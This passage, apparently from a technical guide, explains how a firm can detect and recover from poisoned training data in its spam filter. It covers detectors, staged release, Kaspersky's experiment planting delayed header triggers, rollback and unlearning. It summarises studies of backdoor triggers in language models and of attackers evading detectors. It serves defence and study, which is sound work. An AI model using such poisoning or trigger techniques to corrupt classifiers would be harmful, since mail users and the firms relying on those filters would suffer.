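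Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on a linear model with three datasets: breast cancer measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and the Spambase emails. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and chose the flips one at a time. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the error by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on Spambase. After relabelling with η = 0.5, the error was about the same as with clean labels on Spambase and the cancer data, and slightly higher on the digits.

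The test conditions favoured the defence in some ways. Each training set had only 100 examples, so 20% meant 20 flipped labels. The researchers chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not alter. At the example firm, 20% would be 20,000 labels, half of everything the supplier sent, and the firm would have noticed that from the label count.

The paper also reports several weak cases:

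- Without an attack, relabelling made the filter slightly worse, because it changed some correct labels.
- It is most likely to change correct labels where the two classes overlap. For mail, that would mean things like newsletters and event invitations.
- With a high threshold, the rule changes fewer labels and stops less of the attack.
- The researchers left for later any attacker who tries to avoid detection or makes the poisoned examples support each other.

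The last of these applies to the example firm. Flipping the labels on x of the supplier's 500 campaign messages leaves 600 − x near-copies labelled spam and 6 + x labelled ham. Up to about 297 flips, most of a message's neighbours are labelled spam, and the rule restores the flipped labels. Beyond that, most are labelled ham. With all 500 flipped, 84% of the copies are labelled ham, so the rule would change nearly all of the firm's 100 correct spam labels to ham, completing the attack.

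The fix is to count only neighbours whose labels the firm has checked. Koh and colleagues note that Paudice and colleagues had earlier built an outlier detector that measures distances only to trusted examples. If the trusted set contains ten checked messages from the campaign, they don't have to outvote any unchecked labels, and nobody can flip their labels. If the trusted set contains no messages from a campaign, the nearest trusted messages may be unrelated to it.

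Relabelling helped less in the decision-tree test, where it recovered only about a third of the lost F1 score. Mail datasets are large and have many features, and *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that relabelling and clustering defences do not scale well in either case.

### Features that have not learned the false labels

A neighbour test also depends on how the program measures similarity. Many detectors use the internal features of a trained neural network because raw word counts are crude. If that network was trained on the poisoned corpus, it has already learned to place the poisoned messages among others with the same false label.

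Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters. They used 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and an attack that plants a trigger by changing labels only. Flipping 3% of the labels made the network misclassify 99.7% of the pictures that contained the trigger. The detector counted how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. The researchers kept the detector and the labels fixed and changed only the features, for an attack that made dogs look like cats to the network:

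| Source of the features | Chance that a flipped picture looks more suspicious than a clean one |
|---|---|
| The network trained on the poisoned labels | 55% |
| A public image model that had never seen the labels | 97% |
| The same network trained on clean labels | 99.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last row is only a control, since a firm with clean labels doesn't need a detector.

For mail, the equivalent is to compute similarity with a public language model that the firm has not trained on the supplier's labels. For the same reason, the firm uses the old filter instead of the new one to look for disagreements. Better features don't solve the local-majority problem, though. In the dog test, the attacker had flipped the labels on about 28% of the dogs, so most neighbours of a flipped picture still had correct labels.

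Dey and Islam then retrained the network on the data each detector left, and found that the detector with the better score did not always give the safer model. A method called confident learning, which flags labels that a model's predictions contradict, ranked the flipped labels better on two of the four pairs of classes. On dogs and cats, it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place as Dey and Islam's own method, which compares each picture with the centres of the classes. Beyond a certain point, removing more flipped labels did not weaken the attack further.

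Detection also removes clean data. The strongest earlier defence stopped the attack on one pair by deleting 20% of every class, which would be 20,000 messages at the example firm. The method based on class centres deleted 6% on the same pair and produced a more accurate and safer network. On three harder pairs, however, it left about a quarter of the attack in place. It was also the first to fail when the researchers gave the attacker the defender's code.

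### Detectors for language-model filters

The best recent results on text concern triggers in language models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each training example by its gradient, which is the change that this one example would make to the model's output layer. The gradient is a table of numbers, and a standard decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The program takes the 16 strongest, divides each by their sum to get p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

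`H = −(p₁ × log p₁ + … + p₁₆ × log p₁₆) / log 16`

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when all are equally strong. According to the researchers, poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn both its normal task and the hidden response to the trigger from them. The program puts its cut-off in the gap between the low and high scores.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the examples in four question-answering datasets. The triggers included rare tokens, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style, and each made a 7-billion-parameter model add a malicious link to its answer. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and no trigger worked afterwards. It also found all the poisoned examples at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Two older methods that cluster examples did much worse when most of the data was poisoned.

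On unpoisoned data, the method kept 97% of the examples on average and 89% on the hardest dataset, while the two clustering methods kept averages of 79% and 73%. At the example firm, the method would discard about 1,100 of the supplier's messages at its average rate and 4,300 at its worst. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so scoring a delivery would take 13 to 33 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on spam or flipped labels, and their formula suggests that it would not carry over easily. The gradient is a sum of terms, one for each token of the answer, and each term has one direction. If a spam filter answers with the single token "spam" or "ham" and training counts only that token, there is only one direction, so H is 0 for every message. In the experiments, the added link made the poisoned answers longer than the clean ones, which may explain part of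 the difference in scores.

The researchers tested an attacker who knew the method, padded the questions with ordinary sentences, and put half or more of the correct answer before the link. The method still found every poisoned example. But the researchers designed this attack themselves, and Dey and Islam's best detector also performed well until they tested it against an informed attacker.

Older text filters look for strange wording or a high training loss. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested both methods on poisoned training data for language models. One filter used GPT-2, an older model, to measure how surprising each text was. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged up to 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of exam questions and none of the poison whose trigger depended on meaning. Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%. Ranking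 by training loss did even worse, because nearly all of the poisoned examples had a lower loss than the clean ones. A firm could search the low-loss examples instead, but most of its ordinary mail would be there too.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends using fast filters for a first pass, detectors such as confident learning to decide what people inspect first, and neighbour tests to confirm a suspicion. The example firm could have someone read the 100 highest-scoring messages from each detector along with the random sample, and leave the rest of the file unchanged. This avoids discarding thousands of good messages, or the 100 correct labels that the training-loss detector would remove.

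The survey also warns that poison with plausible labels can escape all of these tools. One example would be genuine, correctly labelled ham in a style that a spammer plans to copy later.

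## Testing the trained filter and withdrawing a poisoned one

Poisoned data that passes the tests on the delivered data does harm only by changing the filter's verdicts. The example firm can look for such changes before it relies on a new filter by scoring the same mail with both the new filter and last month's, which is still running.

### Why the supplier's mail makes a poor test

People usually test a classifier by training it on part of the corpus and counting its errors on the rest. The held-back messages have the same false labels as the training messages, so the poisoned filter scores better on them than a clean one, as in Baracaldo and colleagues' simulation. If an intruder has flipped the campaign's 500 labels and the firm holds back a random 10,000 messages, the poisoned filter matches 51 of the roughly 61 campaign labels among them and a clean filter matches 10. The poisoned filter's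 measured accuracy is then 0.4 percentage points higher.

Testing can also miss a trigger when the test set comes from the same corpus as the training data. If some of the spam in the corpus ends with a planted quotation and has a ham label, so does some of the spam in the test set, and the test counts letting it through as correct.

The test messages need labels that nobody at the supplier could change, as in the trusted set. Even with trusted labels, overall accuracy is a weak measure. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for also measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's target messages that get the verdict the attacker wants. A filter that delivers the whole campaign has an attack success rate of 100%, even if its overall error has barely risen. The firm doesn't know the target, so it has to guess which senders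 and campaigns an attacker would choose and test those separately.

### Releasing a new filter in stages

Google has had to deal with this problem on a large scale. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He recommends a "golden dataset" that every new version must classify accurately before release, and a comparison of each version with the previous one. For the example firm, the procedure could be:

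1. Score the new filter on the trusted set, and count false positives and false negatives separately.
2. Score the same messages with the last good version, and read every message on which the two verdicts differ.
3. Check recent, genuine messages from a list of important senders, and recent spam from a list of known campaigns.
4. Run the new filter on live mail for a week without acting on its verdicts, while the old one still sorts the mail. Bursztein calls this a dark launch.
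5. Release the new filter to a few users from different departments.
6. Release it to everyone, and keep the old version ready to restore.

The NSA guidance calls for validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, so the firm should repeat these steps for every delivery, including those from a supplier that has never caused trouble.

The comparison in step 2 is more informative than the score in step 1. Suppose the trusted set has 2,000 messages and a good filter gets 3% of them wrong. The standard error of that rate is about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise of 0.5 points could easily be chance. Now suppose the old and new filters disagree on 30 messages, and the old one is right about 20 of them. If the filters were equally good, the old one would be right about 20 or more of the 30 only about 5% of the time. Reading the 30 messages takes a few minutes, and if 12 of them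 advertise the same domain, the firm can search the corpus for it.

A filter can score lower on the trusted set without any tampering. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, the language model GPT-2, trained on Ling-Spam, classified only 78% of Enron mail correctly. It missed 32% of the spam and flagged 11% of the ham, although nobody had tampered with either collection. A delivery full of unfamiliar mail could weaken the firm's filter in the same way. The filter's errors would probably be spread over many kinds of mail, whereas an attack on one campaign would concentrate them in that campaign's mail.

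The list of important senders might include the bank, the tax office, the payroll service and the 50 largest customers, with ten recent messages from each. The messages need their full original headers, because an intruder at the supplier can plant headers too. If planted spam had made a bidder's name suspicious, testing these messages would reveal it, while a random trusted set could easily contain nothing from that bidder. The list should stay inside the firm, since it would show an attacker which senders to avoid targeting.

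SpamBayes allows a further check that neural networks do not. The firm can compare the token tables of both versions and list every token that appears in at least 50 messages and whose score has moved by more than 0.3. After the 500 flips, the campaign's domain would be near the top of the list.

Dark launches cover more mail than trials with a few users. Suppose the campaign sends 25 messages a week to the firm's 1,000 mailboxes. A trial group with 50 of those mailboxes will receive about one campaign message in a week, and has a 28% chance of receiving none. During a dark launch, the firm compares both filters' verdicts on all 25. Trials with users are still worthwhile because people notice problems nobody listed in advance, such as a newsletter that has stopped arriving.

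The firm should store everything that affects the verdicts of an old version of the filter: the model or token table, the thresholds, the import script and a list of the corpora that went into it. Keeping only one old version is risky, because the poisoning may have started a month or two before anyone notices it.

### Testing one message at a time

Instead of waiting for the finished filter, the firm can measure what each new message does to a small one. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as Reject On Negative Impact:

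1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail that the filter already uses, half of each set spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under test.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws, and average the results.
5. Leave the message out of the corpus if the average harm is large.

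The training set is small on purpose. One message among 21 has a visible effect, while one among 100,000 has almost none.

The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 messages from each of seven versions of the dictionary attack, in which spam full of everyday words teaches the filter to block legitimate mail. The validation set held about 25 legitimate messages, and every attack message reduced the number classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The worst ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers flagged every attack message and no ordinary spam.

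That is a good result, but from a small test. With no false alarms among 120 messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or 1,000 of the supplier's 40,000 messages. All 120 were spam, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would reject good ham.

The method could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future message, whose words may not occur in any of the 50 validation messages. A campaign with flipped labels can be hard to detect for a similar reason. It makes up 0.6% of the example firm's corpus, so a random set of 50 messages has only a 26% chance of containing any of its mail. If the validation messages come from the poisoned corpus, most of the campaign's messages among them will also have the wrong label.

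Testing the whole delivery would take 40,000 × 5 × 2 = 400,000 small training runs and 40,000 × 5 × 2 × 50 = 20 million verdicts. At 1,000 verdicts a second, SpamBayes would need about five and a half hours. Using the same five draws for every message would nearly halve the time, because the firm would train and test the filters without the extra message only once. A neural filter that took ten seconds per run would need 46 days, but testing by source needs far fewer runs.

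Nelson and colleagues also tried changing the thresholds after an attack instead of removing messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both exceed the old thresholds. They trained a filter on half the corpus, scored the other half, and computed for each possible threshold t

`g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)`

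The lower threshold was set where g was 0.05 or 0.10, and the upper one where g was 0.95 or 0.90. Ham then never went to the spam folder, at any strength of attack. However, the filter marked almost all spam as unsure even when the attack was only 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort it themselves. Moving the thresholds would also not help against flipped campaign labels, which make the filter rank that campaign's spam below real ham.

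### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky ran the most detailed public test of release checks on a working mail filter by poisoning one of its own models. Its researchers describe the experiment in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site, Securelist. The study probably came out in late December 2021, since the site's archive lists it just after a post of December 16, and Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI's machine-learning* linked to it on March 11, 2022.

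The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev introduced in *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (2020). It holds suspicious messages so that the rest of the filter has time to learn about a new campaign before scanning them again. The model uses the Message-Id (a unique identifier that the sender's mail program writes), the X-Mailer field (which names that program) and the order of the technical headers, but not the body of the message. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine on customers' mail, so no person checks them.

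The researchers assumed an attacker who wants Kaspersky's customers to stop receiving mail from a rival company. The attacker finds out which mail program the rival uses and copies its header pattern into messages with blatant advertising or known phishing links. The engine blocks these messages because of their content, and DeepQuarantine then learns from their headers that mail like the rival's is spam. The attacker doesn't need access to Kaspersky's systems, and doesn't need to falsify any labels because the messages really are spam.

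To simulate this, the researchers took clean training and test data and added headers imitating the rival's, with the verdict "spam". The amounts were probably 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, since the article lists "0.1, 1.5 and 10%" but discusses results at 1% and 5%. The test data received the same share of poison as the training data because in practice both come from the same stream of mail. The researchers then measured precision (the share of the model's spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of all spam that the model finds). They also scored real mail from the rival.

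**Plain skewing.** The poisoned messages had the rival's domain in the Message-Id, a random identifier of the right length, and the rival's usual mail program and header order. Precision and recall barely changed at any amount of poison, so the model would have passed its release test. Above 5% poison, the model was strongly biased towards quarantining the rival's real mail. Kaspersky judged this attack impractical because, with 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than five million, and the company's monitoring would probably notice.

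The researchers also hid parts of the headers one at a time to see which ones affected the model's confidence. When there was too little poison to cause errors, the model's confidence depended mainly on the Message-Id. After a successful attack, it depended about equally on all three features.

Some mail programs write the time into the Message-Id. The researchers used the new model's planned release date there as a trigger, so that the model would quarantine the rival's mail on the day the model went live. Precision and recall again hardly moved, and 0.1% poison, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was now enough. At 1%, the model relied mostly on the timestamp and began to quarantine mail from other companies whose Message-Ids also start with one.

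In the third experiment, the trigger was a timestamp a year after the release date, because an attacker is unlikely to know that date. The poisoning had no visible effect in any test before release. A dark launch or a trial with users would not reveal it either, because no real mail would contain the trigger for another year.

These shares do not apply directly to a smaller corpus, because Kaspersky varied only the share of poison, not the corpus size. For the example firm, 0.1% would be 100 messages. If triggers need a roughly fixed number of examples, as the experiments on language models suggest, 100 may be too few.

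### Comparing the scores of two versions

Since precision and recall had revealed no problem, Kaspersky looked for a better way to compare a new model with the last stable one. A benchmark with known answers was not enough, because it goes out of date as mail changes. The researchers tried standard statistical tests of whether two sets of scores differ. With a lot of data, these tests found significant differences even between two clean models, because they detected tiny changes in the shape of the distribution. With less data, they often found no difference, because the sample might not contain any of the rival's mail.

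The researchers then measured how large the difference was instead of whether one existed. They used the Wasserstein distance, which expresses how far the scores in one set would have to move to match those in the other. For two sets of n scores, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

`W = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n`

When the new model scores legitimate mail, most scores are low. If it has learned to quarantine one company's mail, that company's messages form a small hump at the high end of the score distribution.

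The test also needs a measure of normal variation, so the researchers took predictions from models trained on clean data from different periods and resampled them many times to see how large W gets without tampering. A new model fails if its distance from the old one is larger than this variation. The test did not flag clean models. It caught the poisoned models in the first two experiments but not the delayed trigger.

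At the example firm, suppose both filters score 10,000 ham messages, and the scores of 50 of them, all from one customer, rise from 0.02 to 0.95. W is 50 × 0.93 / 10,000, or about 0.005. This change stands out if clean versions usually differ by up to 0.003 from month to month, but not if they differ by up to 0.01. Kaspersky gives no error rates for its test, so it is hard to say how small an attack the test can find. A firm with a short list of important senders can compute W for each sender separately, in which case the same change would give a W of 0.93 for that customer.

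The firm also has to choose test mail that suits the attack. Kaspersky used legitimate mail because its attacker wanted to block messages. Flipped campaign labels teach the filter to treat spam as ham, so their effect would show up in the scores of recent, correctly labelled spam. W compares only the two distributions of scores, so if 50 messages swap scores with another 50, W is 0. The firm can catch such changes by listing the messages whose own scores have changed most.

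For delayed triggers, Kaspersky recommends a detailed audit of the data and tests of the model's resistance to such attacks. Two checks would help if the trigger is a timestamp. One is to search the corpus for messages whose Message-Id contains a date far from the time the server received them. The poisoned messages in the third experiment would have carried dates at least a year ahead. The other is to take real messages from important senders, change their header dates to each week of the next two years, and score them. Both checks depend on someone suspecting a date trigger, and a trigger could be almost anything else.

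No mail provider seems to have published a comparable attack on its own filter since. But providers have described several failures of their filters in production, which show what withdrawing a filter involves.

### Restoring the old filter

When the firm finds tampering in a corpus that it has already used, it needs to act in roughly this order:

1. Stop all training, and move the corpus to read-only storage where no training job can reach it. The firm should not delete it, because it is the evidence.
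2. Restore the last filter that did not use it.
3. Find every other version of the filter that did.
4. Remove the poisoned source and retrain, then repeat the release procedure.
5. Rescan the mail that the poisoned filter delivered and blocked.
6. Inform the supplier and other users of the corpus.

Bursztein advises planning and testing this process before an attack, including who to call and how to pause the filter during the investigation. Even a large provider can be slow to restore an old model. On April 25, 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. According to DigitPatrox, Microsoft announced on May 1 that it had restored the previous working version. This was a bug, not an attack, and its effect was obvious to users. A poisoned filter that misclassifies one campaign may go unnoticed for much longer.

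The old filter was not trained on spam campaigns that started later, so restoring it leaves the firm less protected against them. In the example firm's case, the training data lacks about a month of new spam. In the meantime, the firm could hold the messages on which the old and new filters disagree and scan them again later, as DeepQuarantine does.

The firm finds the affected versions from the list of corpora it stored with each one. Suppose it has released three versions since October, and version 13 was a retraining two weeks after version 12 to include users' corrections:

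| Version | Supplier's delivery | Firm's own mail | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | October | Up to October | No, if the October labels pass the same checks |
| 12 | November | Up to November | Yes |
| 13 | November | Up to November, plus two weeks labelled partly by version 12 | Yes, in both parts |

If the firm lets its filter train on its own verdicts, version 13 can still learn from wrong labels after the firm removes the supplier's file. Version 12 delivered the campaign as ham, so the firm's own mail now contains campaign messages labelled as ham. The firm has to discard every label that version 12 set, or have a person check them.

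Poisoning can also spread to models built on the poisoned one, according to the NSA guidance. If a subsidiary fine-tuned its own filter from version 12, that filter belongs on the list too.

### Tracing the poison to its source

Before retraining, the firm needs to know how much to remove. In SpamBayes, it can trace an error backwards from a single message:

1. Take a spam message that the filter delivered, and list the tokens that contributed most to its score.
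2. Pick those that score low although they appear in the advertisement, such as the campaign's domain.
3. Find the training messages that contain them and have a ham label.
4. Look up those messages in the supplier's provenance log.
5. Check everything else that the same account, batch or hour produced.

In the example, step 3 returns 506 messages. Six are copies that staff forwarded, and the other 500 come from the supplier. If the log shows that account 5512 changed all 500 labels in an hour, the firm should also distrust that account's other labels, including those on campaigns the firm has not yet checked.

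A neural filter has no token table, so the firm has to experiment. If the supplier has 20 labelling accounts and one is to blame, the firm can leave out half of them, retrain, and see whether the filter still delivers the campaign. If it does, the bad account is among those the firm kept. Repeating this finds the account in at most five rounds, while leaving out one account at a time could take up to 20 retrainings. Influence estimates could replace some of these retrainings.

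The search fails if two accounts each planted enough messages to do the damage alone, because leaving out either one changes nothing. Adding one account's messages at a time to a filter trained on clean mail avoids this problem. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested a similar variant.

Tracing also requires at least one known wrong verdict, so it cannot find a trigger that has not yet fired. After a confirmed break-in, it is therefore safest to treat everything the intruder could write to as suspect. If the intruder had access to the supplier's database, that includes the whole delivery.

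### Removing the poison with and without full retraining

Full retraining starts again from a clean state, without the poisoned messages. For a fine-tuned language model, the clean state is the original public model or a copy saved before the first poisoned delivery. Continuing to train last month's filter is not full retraining. Full retraining removes the influence of every message the firm leaves out, but not of poisoned messages it has failed to identify.

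Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. For SpamBayes, unlearning is exact and takes very little computation. The token scores depend only on counts, so the firm can subtract each poisoned message from the counts for the label it had in training. Subtracting the 500 flipped messages from the ham counts raises the score of the campaign's domain from 0.17 to 0.94, and adding them to the spam counts raises it to 0.99. The result is identical to that of retraining on the corrected corpus, provided the firm still has the messages, knows which label each one had, and splits them into tokens the same way as before.

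A filter that combines the votes of smaller filters may need only partial retraining. In Levine and Feizi's method, each message affects only one of k small filters, so the firm has to retrain only those that learned from a poisoned message. With 1,000 small filters, the 500 flipped messages would affect about 394 of them. With ten, all ten would need retraining. If the firm instead trains one filter per source, it can simply stop counting the vote of the filter trained on the poisoned source.

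There is no such shortcut for ordinary neural networks, because every training step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. Approximate methods either estimate how the poisoned data changed the weights and reverse the change, or train the model further so that it does worse on those data. Neither gives the weights the model would have had without the poisoned data. The firm can check whether the filter now classifies the campaign correctly, but it can't test for a trigger it doesn't know about. Like retraining, approximate methods need the complete list of poisoned messages. If the firm identifies only 250 of 500 planted messages, the other 250 may be enough to keep a trigger working.

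Continuing to train on clean mail does not need such a list, but it is less reliable. The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but warns that this works only during training and cannot repair a finished model. Souly and colleagues did see a trigger weaken during further training, but a firm would need to have the trigger to measure whether it had become too weak to work.

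Unlearning is attractive for very large models because they are expensive to train. A spam filter trained on 100,000 messages probably takes only hours to retrain, even if it is a fine-tuned language model. The example firm therefore has little reason to use approximate unlearning, except as a stopgap during full retraining.

The retrained filter has to go through the release procedure again, and it should also have to block every checked campaign message in the trusted set.

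### Rescanning old mail

A restored filter classifies only new mail, so the poisoned filter's errors remain in users' mailboxes. Gmail had a similar problem after an outage on January 24, 2026, when its spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google (2026). TechBriefly's *Saturday Gmail glitch causes email delays and misclassified warnings* (2026) reported Google's statement that wrong spam warnings might remain on messages that had arrived before the fix.

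If the example firm receives 5,000 messages a day and the poisoned filter ran for two weeks, the firm has 70,000 messages to rescan. SpamBayes could do that in a couple of minutes. The firm scans them first with the restored filter and later with the retrained one, whose training data includes more recent campaigns.

If the campaign was phishing, the delivered spam is the more urgent problem. Moving the messages out of the inbox doesn't help someone who has already entered a password, so the firm should contact everyone who received them and find out who followed the link.

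Blocked ham is harder to recover, because mail systems often delete the contents of spam folders after a few weeks. The firm should turn off automatic deletion as soon as it suspects poisoning, and can then release messages that the restored filter accepts. Microsoft has released blocked mail on a larger scale. In February 2026, after an updated rule for detecting malicious links had quarantined legitimate mail, its engineers worked on releasing the messages while checking that their links were no longer blocked, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. After another false alarm, which affected messages with images, Microsoft automatically unblocked and redelivered more than 99% of the mail, according to SC Media's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware*.

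Mail that the server rejected is not in any folder. In Rspamd, for example, a poisoned Bayes component could have pushed some legitimate messages over the rejection limit. The firm would have only the server's log, but it can search the log for known customers and suppliers and ask them to resend their messages.

### Informing the supplier and other users

The firm should call the supplier at a number it already has, because an intruder in the supplier's systems may also be reading its email. The supplier needs the checksum of the delivery, the identifiers of the mislabeled messages, and the accounts and times from the log. The firm should ask when the intruder first had access, which other deliveries are affected, and whether the signing key was on a system the intruder could reach. If it was, the firm has to stop accepting signatures made with that key, including those on a corrected delivery.

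Only the supplier knows who else bought the corpus, so the contract should require the supplier to warn the other buyers. If the corpus is public, the firm can contact the maintainer and the sites that host copies. The firm should give the checksum and a few example messages so that other users can confirm the problem in their own files. It should remove customers' personal details from anything it publishes.
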